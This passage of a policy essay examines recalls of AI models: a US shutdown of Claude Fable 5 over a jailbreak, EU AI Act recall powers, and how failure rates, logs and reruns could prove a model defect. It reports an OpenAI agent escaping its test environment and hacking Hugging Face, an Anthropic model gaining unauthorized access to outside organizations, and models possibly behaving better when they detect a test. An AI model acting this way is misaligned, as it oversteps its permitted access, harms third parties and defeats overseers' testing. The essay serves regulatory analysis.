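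This is the main evidence for the claim that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, made in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and elsewhere. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, and it could formally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the connection in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

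A developer that ignores the voluntary process risks an order like the one Anthropic received. The system still differs from ordinary licensing in an important way, because applicants for a license normally know what they have to prove. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August but did not release it.

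*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November the White House still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer that takes part presumably learns the terms that apply to it, but its customers and competitors cannot check whether officials apply the same terms to everyone.

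### Measured against a vehicle recall

| Step | Contested vehicle recall | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Name the defect | NHTSA publishes a provisional finding | Lutnick named a risk of diversion, but no fault in the models |
| Show the evidence | The manufacturer gets the information behind the finding | Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence |
| Hear a reply | In writing or at a public meeting, before a final order | Officials say they asked for a fix; the ban then took effect at once |
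| Specify a remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | The two sides negotiated one after the shutdown |
| Allow a court challenge | The government must prove the defect to a judge | Narrow grounds only; a customer sued |

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about most of the same gaps in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether he had tested other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what the company had to do to bring the models back online.

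But the vehicle procedure would have been far too slow for this case. Even NHTSA's unusually quick order against the DTN air bag inflators took more than six months. NHTSA can usually let people keep driving while it argues with a manufacturer, because failures are spread over years and each one hurts only a few people. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and a single skilled user might then attack many computer systems.

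Officials who learn of a narrow jailbreak on a Friday cannot know by that evening whether someone will broaden it over the weekend. Fable 5 had been in public use for only three days, so the lack of any known harm was weak evidence that it was safe.

A mistaken shutdown is also easier to undo than a mistaken vehicle recall. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls, whereas a carmaker that has replaced a million good parts cannot get its money back. The shutdown still hurt defenders, who lost tools they were using, and businesses like Legion, which lost a model they had built products on. But if the government has good reason to fear a serious attack, it makes sense to switch the model off first and debate the decision afterwards.

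There is a good case for some secrecy too. A public notice describing the jailbreak before Anthropic had blocked it would have taught attackers how to use it, and the government may have had intelligence it could not reveal about foreign interest in the models. Neither concern explains why officials would withhold written evidence from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. The ban on its foreign employees was also self-defeating because, as Rozenshtein noted, it could have shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

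The argument from urgency also weakens with time. It could justify the first few days of the shutdown, but Lutnick did not ease the ban for two weeks, and he did not publish what Anthropic had to do to end it. Fable 5 was offline for longer than the 15 days that NHTSA allowed for comments on the DTN order. In that time, the department could have sent Anthropic its evidence, taken a written reply and published a decision with reasons.

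## The European Union's power to withdraw or recall an AI model

Lutnick used an export control law to take Claude Fable 5 offline, whereas the European Union's AI Act provides directly for removing an AI product. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is roughly a product that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build systems on top of it.

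National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises models, through its AI Office. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

### What the Act means by "recall"

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after it has reached deployers, the businesses, public bodies and professionals who use it. A withdrawal aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The free repair that American vehicle law calls a recall would be corrective action under the AI Act. The shutdown of Fable 5 would be closer to a recall under the Act because it took away a model people were already using.

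The AI Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall cover only AI systems. The Act also lets the Commission ask for the recall of a model, but doesn't define what that involves. For a hosted model, it presumably means switching off access in the EU, which would also disable products that other companies had built on the model. Switching off access would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

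### Orders against AI systems

The national procedure, in Article 79, begins when an authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act uses the definition of risk from a 2019 regulation on product surveillance, under which the potential harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. This standard is close to the "unreasonable risk" of American vehicle law, and it takes foreseeable misuse into account, much as Judge Leventhal did in the wheels case.

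The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, so a company may be able to train a filter in time, but retraining a large model could take much longer.

If the company does not act in time, the authority must provisionally restrict or remove the system in its own country. It sends the Commission and the other member states a description of the fault and the risk, along with the company's arguments. If none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright bans, the Act treats the measure as justified. The provisional measure goes further than NHTSA's provisional notification, which only warns owners.

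The 2019 regulation gives the company a right to a hearing. Authorities must state their exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though they can skip the hearing if the danger is urgent.

Under Article 82 of the Act, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk, the authority must make the company remove the risk. This rule resembles the defect ground in American vehicle law. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas such as education and the courts.

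The Act is much less clear about how much evidence an authority needs. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no failure rate and gives no guidance on comparing a system with its rivals. It also does not say which side loses if the data are missing. American vehicle safety law was just as vague in 1966, and judges had to work out its meaning in contested cases. A low threshold makes sense for opening an evaluation, when officials may have only a few reports, but it is harder to defend for a recall, which can put a company out of business.

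A recital, or explanatory note, reproduced by Springlex (2024) limits the risk procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems, and systems that both present a risk and breach the Act's transparency rules. An ordinary chatbot in none of these categories would seem to fall outside the procedure, even if it were dangerous.

Providers of high-risk systems also have duties under Article 20. A provider with "reason to consider" that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform its distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. That wording would have made it harder for GM to delay reporting its ignition switch defect by keeping the matter from its recall committee.

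### Requests to withdraw a model

The Commission can begin a case against a model by demanding information under Article 91 of the AI Act, including the documents a provider has to keep and anything else officials need to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can ask for access to the model through its API, or for the source code.

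The Commission can then use Article 93 to "request" that the provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can back this request with a fine under Article 101 if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk €600 million. A rich provider might still pay the fine and leave the model online, because Article 101 provides no daily penalty for continued refusal.

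Oddly, Article 93, read literally, requires the Commission to have more evidence to request a risk-reducing measure, such as a better filter, than to request the model's removal. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A request for removal need only be "necessary and appropriate".

European judges might well reject that reading, because EU law generally requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works. Article 94 also gives model providers the same right to a hearing as companies that sell systems. Officials may need to act on a jailbreak before an evaluation is finished, but a short restriction would be enough. Permanent removal should require at least as much evidence as a repair.

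The definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Anthropic said that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code as the jailbroken Fable 5. If so, that code alone would probably not have shown a systemic risk. A jailbreak could have shown one if it released hacking abilities found only in Mythos-class models.

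If a provider offers during a "structured dialogue" to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also close the case by making the offer legally binding. A binding commitment would avoid the weakness of GM's voluntary X-car recalls if officials specify a result they can check, such as how often a known jailbreak still works.

### Who has to report an incident

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly causes one of the harms listed in the Act:

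| Harm | Latest report after learning of the incident |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to widespread breaches of laws protecting individuals. Within these limits, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", or, after a death, as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report and add the rest later. Under this rule, GM's uncertainty about why later Cobalts were safe would not have justified waiting.

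The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the cause. This rule is sensible for software and could prevent the sort of confusion that GM's unchanged part number caused. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act sets no number of days, although some American state laws set deadlines for AI developers. The Commission's guidance was due by August 2, 2025, but it published only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham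 & Watkins, the draft did not cover this duty, though the Commission later issued a reporting template for these models.

These rules mostly apply only after harm has happened. The Fable 5 jailbreak had caused no known injury or damage, so it would probably not have counted as a serious incident. American carmakers must report a defect within five days even if it has harmed no one, but the Act has no equally clear duty to report a dangerous weakness in a model.

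### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in the listed sensitive areas, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. The delay covers the Article 20 duty to correct or recall a system. The regulation did not formally postpone Articles 73 and 79, but they will have little practical effect on high-risk systems until the requirements for those systems apply.

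National authorities may not have been ready anyway. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their contact point. By March 2026 only eight had done so, Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Authorities can already act against systems that breach the Act's bans, and the July amendments added a ban relevant to jailbreaks. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not designed to generate such material still breaches the ban if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the output is both reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification.

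Under the recital to the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore could not defend an ineffective filter by showing that its competitors' filters were equally ineffective. The test covers only a narrow class of harms, but it is much more specific than anything in Article 79 or 93.

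The amendments also gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a large AI company. The Office can order a recall of these systems and fine the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. It must send the company its preliminary findings before finding a breach, and it must publish the final decision. If a chatbot breaches a ban, these powers are stronger than the Commission's power to make a request about the underlying model.

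### Questions but no recall so far

The Commission's powers over models took effect on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it.

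The hardest case so far involves models that caused trouble during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI model acting on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

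Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A recall would achieve nothing against an unreleased model anyway. But if the developer sells a similar model, an escape during testing is evidence about that product, and the Commission has good reason to ask about it.

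By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). As of early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, fine or recall of any model.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the first requests left out some providers because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

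Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act treats AI as a fixed product whose risks stay fairly stable after release, which fits poorly with agents that act and adapt on their own. They also think that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action, and that governments lack the expertise and money to enforce the Act.

The July amendments partly address this by bringing more systems under the AI Office, but national authorities generally still supervise systems that one company builds on another company's model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The amendments also provide for the Office to have adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. In July, the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act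 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In a recent open letter described by Uuk, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. This is a good reason for the Commission to start with an evaluation, since so far it has mostly had the companies' own accounts. NHTSA's experience with GM shows how badly a regulator can go wrong by relying on such accounts.

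## What would prove a defect in an AI model

The AI Act lets the European Commission request the recall of a model, but it doesn't specify how often or how badly the model must fail. American vehicle law had the same gap until judges defined a defect as a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes foreseeable misuse.

A similar rule for AI could treat a deployed model as having a safety-related defect if it produces a specified kind of dangerous output or action a significant number of times, in ordinary use or foreseeable misuse. The more harm a single failure could do, the fewer failures would be needed to make the number significant. As with the truck wheels, investigators would not have to explain the cause, which helps because developers often can't explain it either. The other terms of the definition are harder to apply to a model than to a wheel.

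### Which product has the defect

A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was not evidence of a defect in Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but different safeguards. A recall should apply to the model as people use it on a given date, including its safeguards and settings.

The date matters because one product name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version gave acceptable responses 77% of the time, and the October version 91%. A finding that "GPT-5" was defective would not identify which version was at fault, just as a part number would not identify which of GM's ignition switches to recall.

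When one company builds a product on another company's model, investigators can run the model with and without the product's instructions and tools. The product is probably at fault if the dangerous behavior appears only with them, and the model is probably at fault if the behavior appears in many products. Researchers still disagree about where a model ends and a system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) tries to resolve this, but investigators who run this test would often not need to settle the question.

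Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her teenage son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google, which Garcia said had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in an integration that caused the defect.

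The ruling was preliminary. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the judge treated Character.AI as a product for these claims without holding that it is one. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

### What counts as a failure

It is harder to agree on whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous than on whether a wheel has broken. An agency would need a written description of the failure that independent graders could apply with similar results. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a court could not rely on borderline cases. An agency could count only responses that nearly all graders consider dangerous, such as suicide instructions given to someone who has said he wants to die, and exclude those that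 were merely cold or clumsy.

A recall law would also have to decide whether good answers cancel out bad ones. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. OpenAI said in its defense, quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis hotlines, people he trusted and other help. If true, this is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but it does not show that ChatGPT never failed, just as a hundred good stops do not show that a brake never failed. The natural unit to count is a conversation with at least one clearly dangerous answer. Single-question tests are a poor substitute because some safeguards weaken in long conversations, a problem OpenAI says it has worked on.

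Failures are also different from injuries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, separates conversations that could undermine a user's judgment from those with signs that this had happened. A recall standard should count the first kind as failures, just as the appeals court found GM's steering arms dangerous even without a serious injury. Evidence of actual harm would then help show how severe a typical failure is.

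### What the published rates leave out

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures for sensitive conversations. It compares its October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the August version:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in substandard responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
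| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

*Who's in Charge?* estimates that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. But these are rates of distress among users, and many of those people presumably got good answers. OpenAI published how far the failure rate fell but not the rate itself. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If those were shares of the 1.2 million people, the remaining failures would affect 42,000 people a week in the first case and 420 in the second.

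OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A regulator would have to demand the error rate for ordinary traffic.

Proving a defect would also require choosing a denominator for the failure rate. In the air bag case, ARC divided the ruptures by all its inflators, and NHTSA divided them by the inflators that had fired. A developer could similarly divide dangerous answers about suicide by all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with suicide. The resulting rate would be accurate but a very poor measure of the risk to a suicidal user.

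### One conversation in a million

If a model fails dangerously in one of every million conversations and people have 500 million conversations with it a week, it will fail dangerously about 500 times a week, or 26,000 times a year.

A developer that tried 10,000 random test conversations before release would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. By the 3/*n* rule from the air bag case, excluding this rate with 95% confidence would take about three million tests without a failure. The public has that many conversations with the model every hour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that failures almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur at noticeable rates after release.

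Comparing two versions takes even more data. Investigators would need roughly 45 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved the failure rate. Ordinary use would supply these conversations in about 15 hours, but someone would still have to be able to recognize the failures.

Investigators need far fewer tests if they know which conversations to test. Suppose all the failures happen in conversations about suicide, which make up one conversation in 2,000. The 500 weekly failures then come from 250,000 conversations, a rate of one in 500, and about 1,500 tests of that type without a failure would rule out a rate that high. Complaints are therefore valuable even when they can't be used to measure a rate, because they can help investigators identify which conversations to test.

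When nobody knows what triggers a failure, it may still be possible to estimate the failure rate with fewer runs than direct measurement takes. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studied models that occasionally write faulty code. Each model typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, and measuring the rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs in total. To estimate the rates, the researchers exaggerated the unwanted behavior until it was common enough to count, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates, and extended the line to the ordinary models. The estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts.

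With an error of that size, the estimate for the model in the example could be anywhere from 200 to 1,250 failures a week. This is accurate enough to justify an investigation, but a court should want more evidence before ordering a recall, because a line that fits one kind of failure may not fit another.

### How severity should change the threshold

Whether 500 failures a week is a significant number depends on what happens next. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, the model seriously injures about 26 people a year. If the failures are bad restaurant recommendations, nobody needs a recall. An agency could set different requirements for different harms:

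| Worst plausible result of one failure | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths | Help that lets someone build a weapon they could not otherwise have built | One failure that investigators can reproduce |
| One death or serious injury | Encouraging a suicidal user | Several confirmed failures and an estimated rate above a published limit |
| Minor injury | Bad advice about a sprained ankle | A high rate, clearly worse than that of comparable models or a sensible adult |
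| No injury | Wrong dates in a history essay | None would be enough, because this is not a safety defect |

The limit in the second row is the hardest to set. NHTSA argued in the ARC case that any expected rupture was too many, but under that standard, every widely used model would be defective. With 500 million conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations still happens about once every two weeks. The agency should therefore publish a limit before it investigates anyone, even if the first one is somewhat arbitrary. Developers could then design and test to that limit, and officials would find it harder to adjust it to suit a particular company.

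A regulator should need fewer failures to prove a defect when the failures are severe, but it should need equally strong proof that they happened. In the ARC case, NHTSA sometimes used the horror of a rupture to help show that 51 million inflators were defective. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) separates the strength of the evidence behind a decision from the consequences of getting it wrong, though in a different setting, decisions about people's jobs and health care.

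### Jailbreaks and overloaded trucks

GM had to allow for owners who modestly overloaded their trucks, but not for loads that nobody could foresee. A user who rephrases a refused request as fiction, or pastes in a jailbreak already circulating online, is much like the owner who modestly overloads a truck. Developers know that people do this, so the resulting failures should count toward proving a defect. An attack that takes experts weeks to develop is more like an unforeseeable load, such as 12,000 pounds.

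But the truck owners did not want their wheels to break, whereas a person using a jailbreak wants the safeguard to fail. A developer can't call deliberate attacks on a safeguard unforeseeable, just as a lock maker can't call burglary unforeseeable. How much effort the developer should expect from attackers depends on what the safeguard protects. Few people would spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to write insults, but if a model could help to make a biological weapon, the people to worry about are those who would spend weeks trying to get that help.

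The failure rate in ordinary conversations is nearly irrelevant to a jailbreak because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. An attack that works once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300, which a simple program can make. Investigators should instead measure how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to obtain a particular kind of help. They should also consider what the developer has told its customers, because a developer that advertises safeguards that resist experts would have trouble describing an expert attack as abuse.

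Open-weight models are a harder case because developers know before release that some users will remove the model's refusals with modest further training. This misuse is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, but if every failure after such training counted as a defect, almost any capable open-weight model would be defective. It seems reasonable to count such failures only for the most severe harms, where the developer should have asked what the model could do without its safeguards.

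OpenAI has raised foreseeability as a defense in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This may be a good defense against one victim's claim for damages, but it would be a weak answer to a recall, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be planning violence, even if it doesn't know which ones.

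### When rival models fail too

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that much weaker models could write the same exploit code. This is a good argument when the harm comes from information that users can take away, because repairing one model protects almost nobody if ten others will provide the same code.

The argument fails when the harm happens in the conversation itself. A model that encourages a suicidal user endangers that user whether or not its rivals would have done the same. If every leading model had this fault, the agency could compare their responses with those of trained crisis workers. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI wrote ideal responses for this purpose. The EU's new ban on certain sexual images offers another approach, requiring safeguards that both match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

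A later version of the developer's own model may be the most useful comparison for proving a defect, since it shows what that company could achieve. In American product-liability cases, courts often consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this test to the driverless taxi company Cruise, which recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make a car pull over after a collision while a pedestrian was still under it. The paper argues that a safer procedure was feasible and that Cruise's recall filing confirmed the fault in the old one.

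If every update counted as proof that the previous version was defective, developers would have a reason to update less or to hide what they had changed. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove an earlier defect, for much the same reason. A recall agency could adopt a similar rule, proving the defect from the older model's failures and using the newer version only to show that a repair is possible.

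### Who has to produce the logs

A model's developer often holds most of the conversations, as GM held most of the reports of broken wheels, and this is a strong argument for a rebuttable presumption like the one in the wheels case. The agency would first have to show, from transcripts, logs or tests, that a particular version had produced a significant number of dangerous failures, and check that nobody had forged the transcripts. A court would then presume a defect unless the developer proved that the failures were much rarer than they seemed, came from attacks it could not have foreseen, or could not hurt anyone.

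A transcript of a model's dangerous output resembles a broken wheel more than a skid, because the dangerous words are there to read. The obvious objection is the X-car case, in which the court refused to make GM explain thousands of skids. But a driver who spun on a wet road could not tell whether the brakes had locked too early.

It is much weaker evidence of how the words affected the reader. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that plaintiffs should first have to identify the design decision at fault, show that the danger was foreseeable and a sensible precaution was available, and connect the failure to the injury. It also points out that mental health injuries rarely have a single source. These requirements are fair for someone seeking compensation, but a recall requires only proof of unreasonable risk. An agency could therefore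 show that a model encourages suicidal users without having to prove that it caused any particular death.

Sometimes the logs will not exist. Judge Leventhal thought that a manufacturer able to collect safety data should not benefit from failing to collect it. An AI developer may have a better excuse if a user asked it to delete a conversation or the law required it to. The missing conversations should count against the developer only if it could lawfully have kept something useful, such as a random sample without names or a count of safety alerts.

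The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation claims for products, including software, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims will have to prove a defect but not fault, and courts can presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence they have ordered it to produce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts disputes over what "defect" means in complex, adaptive systems.

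### What investigators can rerun

Nobody managed to reproduce the X-car skids, but an investigator with the right version of a model can load a conversation up to the point where it went wrong and generate the next answer 10,000 times. One rerun is not enough, because a language model calculates probabilities for possible next pieces of text and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. The same question can therefore get a safe answer in one run and a dangerous one in the next. If 1% of the answers from that point are dangerous, 10,000 reruns will produce about 100 of them.

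Reproducing a failure by rerunning a logged conversation would show that the failure is real, but the failure rate in those reruns would exaggerate how common it is, because investigators chose the conversation for its bad outcome. They would need a random sample of logs to estimate the overall rate. They can also change one thing at a time, such as by switching off a filter, removing an instruction or substituting the previous version. If the failures stop when they restore an old filter, they have found a repair without having to explain anything about the weights.

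When dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate program for searching the logs can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a program catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a week with 500 dangerous conversations among 500 million, it would flag 495 of them and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. OpenAI describes the same problem in its own monitoring and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Human reviewers would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations, and a sample of the unflagged ones to see what the program had missed.

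Privacy limits how closely anyone can check users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* used an AI model to group conversations and describe each group without quoting users at length. That is a good way to find a pattern, but a court would want to see the exact words in at least some cases. Users who complain can consent to sharing theirs, but they are not a random sample.

Even a very large study has limits. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often GPT-5 models would misbehave after launch and compared the forecasts with about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. It used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to learn from their data, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through other companies' software. Even without those gaps, a sample of that size would have a 27%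 chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs an average of once per million conversations.

Rerunning a failure can be worthless if the developer has changed the system without announcing it. If the developer has altered a filter since the failure and kept no copy of the old one, investigators will be testing a different product. They need an archive of the weights, safeguards and standing instructions in use on each date.

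A model may also recognize that it is in a test and behave better than it does with the public. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A model might pick up a similar habit in training without anyone intending it. Made-up test questions often look artificial, so the deployment study also tested whether models were less likely to suspect a test in its simulated conversations than in handwritten ones. Investigators could compare test results with a random sample of real logs, and should trust the logs if the model does much worse in them.

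### Complaints after a news story

After 53 million people saw a film of a spinning X-car, complaints rose sharply, and the court discounted them. Publicity could easily drive up complaints about chatbots too. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026). By July about two dozen suits alleged that ChatGPT had led people to harm themselves or others, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). AEI notes that law firms are advertising for such clients. The growth in lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT was getting more dangerous.

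Investigators can correct for this bias much better than NHTSA could in 1983. Conversation logs are dated and their text is fixed, so later publicity cannot change what a model wrote. Investigators can match each complaint to its log and measure the failure rate in a random sample of logs from before the first news story. Later logs are less reliable because curious users and journalists will have tried to provoke the same failure. Investigators comparing models should also use random samples of conversations about the same subject, because a famous chatbot will attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same fault.

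### The case against "defect"

Unlike a wheel, a general-purpose model has no fixed job, and its developer can't list the right answer to every question. The model also makes errors in normal operation. In a related argument, Google told a court in May 2026 that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product-liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company was asking the court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide.

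Another objection is that a chatbot's outputs are more like the contents of a book. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites the *Winter* case, in which people fell ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. They lost their product-liability claim against the publisher because the law covered the physical book, not the ideas in it. The R Street Institute similarly regards most AI development as editorial decision-making that the First Amendment protects.

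Some critics think defects in AI models are too hard to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and design-defect law are hard to apply when an opaque algorithm causes harm and nobody can identify a human error. It suggests liability without proof of fault as a possible alternative. That might compensate victims more reliably, but a regulator would still need a way to decide which models to repair.

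The courts have not settled any of this. The Florida judge said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and in April 2026 another federal judge refused to pause a suit over his death while a state court considered hers. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling was procedural and based on doubt that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. Two jury verdicts in March 2026 in cases against social media companies focused on design, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes as a way around the free-speech defense. The verdicts may encourage similar claims against chatbots, although chatbots write their own text rather than recommending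 other people's posts.

The objection about fixed jobs is weaker than it looks. In the wheels case, the court judged the part by its performance on the road, so it did not need a complete specification. Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, for example, describes in detail good and bad responses to people in distress, and it measures how often its models fall short. A recall would concern one kind of failure, so nobody would have to judge the whole model. Unlike the publisher in *Winter*, which printed a fixed text, an AI developer can observe how its product responds and change it.

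The free-speech objection is stronger, and it should limit which failures an agency can pursue. An order to stop a model from giving suicide instructions to people in crisis seems defensible, but one to stop it from expressing an unpopular opinion would not be, even if officials called the opinion dangerous.

The concept of a defect also works badly for gradual harms. Emotional reliance on a chatbot may build up over months through replies that are each harmless. Experts often disagree about when it becomes unhealthy, so counting failures would miss much of the problem. Regulators would do better to address such reliance with a standard for all developers, as NHTSA eventually proposed for brakes that locked the rear wheels first.

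## Who would investigate, order and review an AI recall

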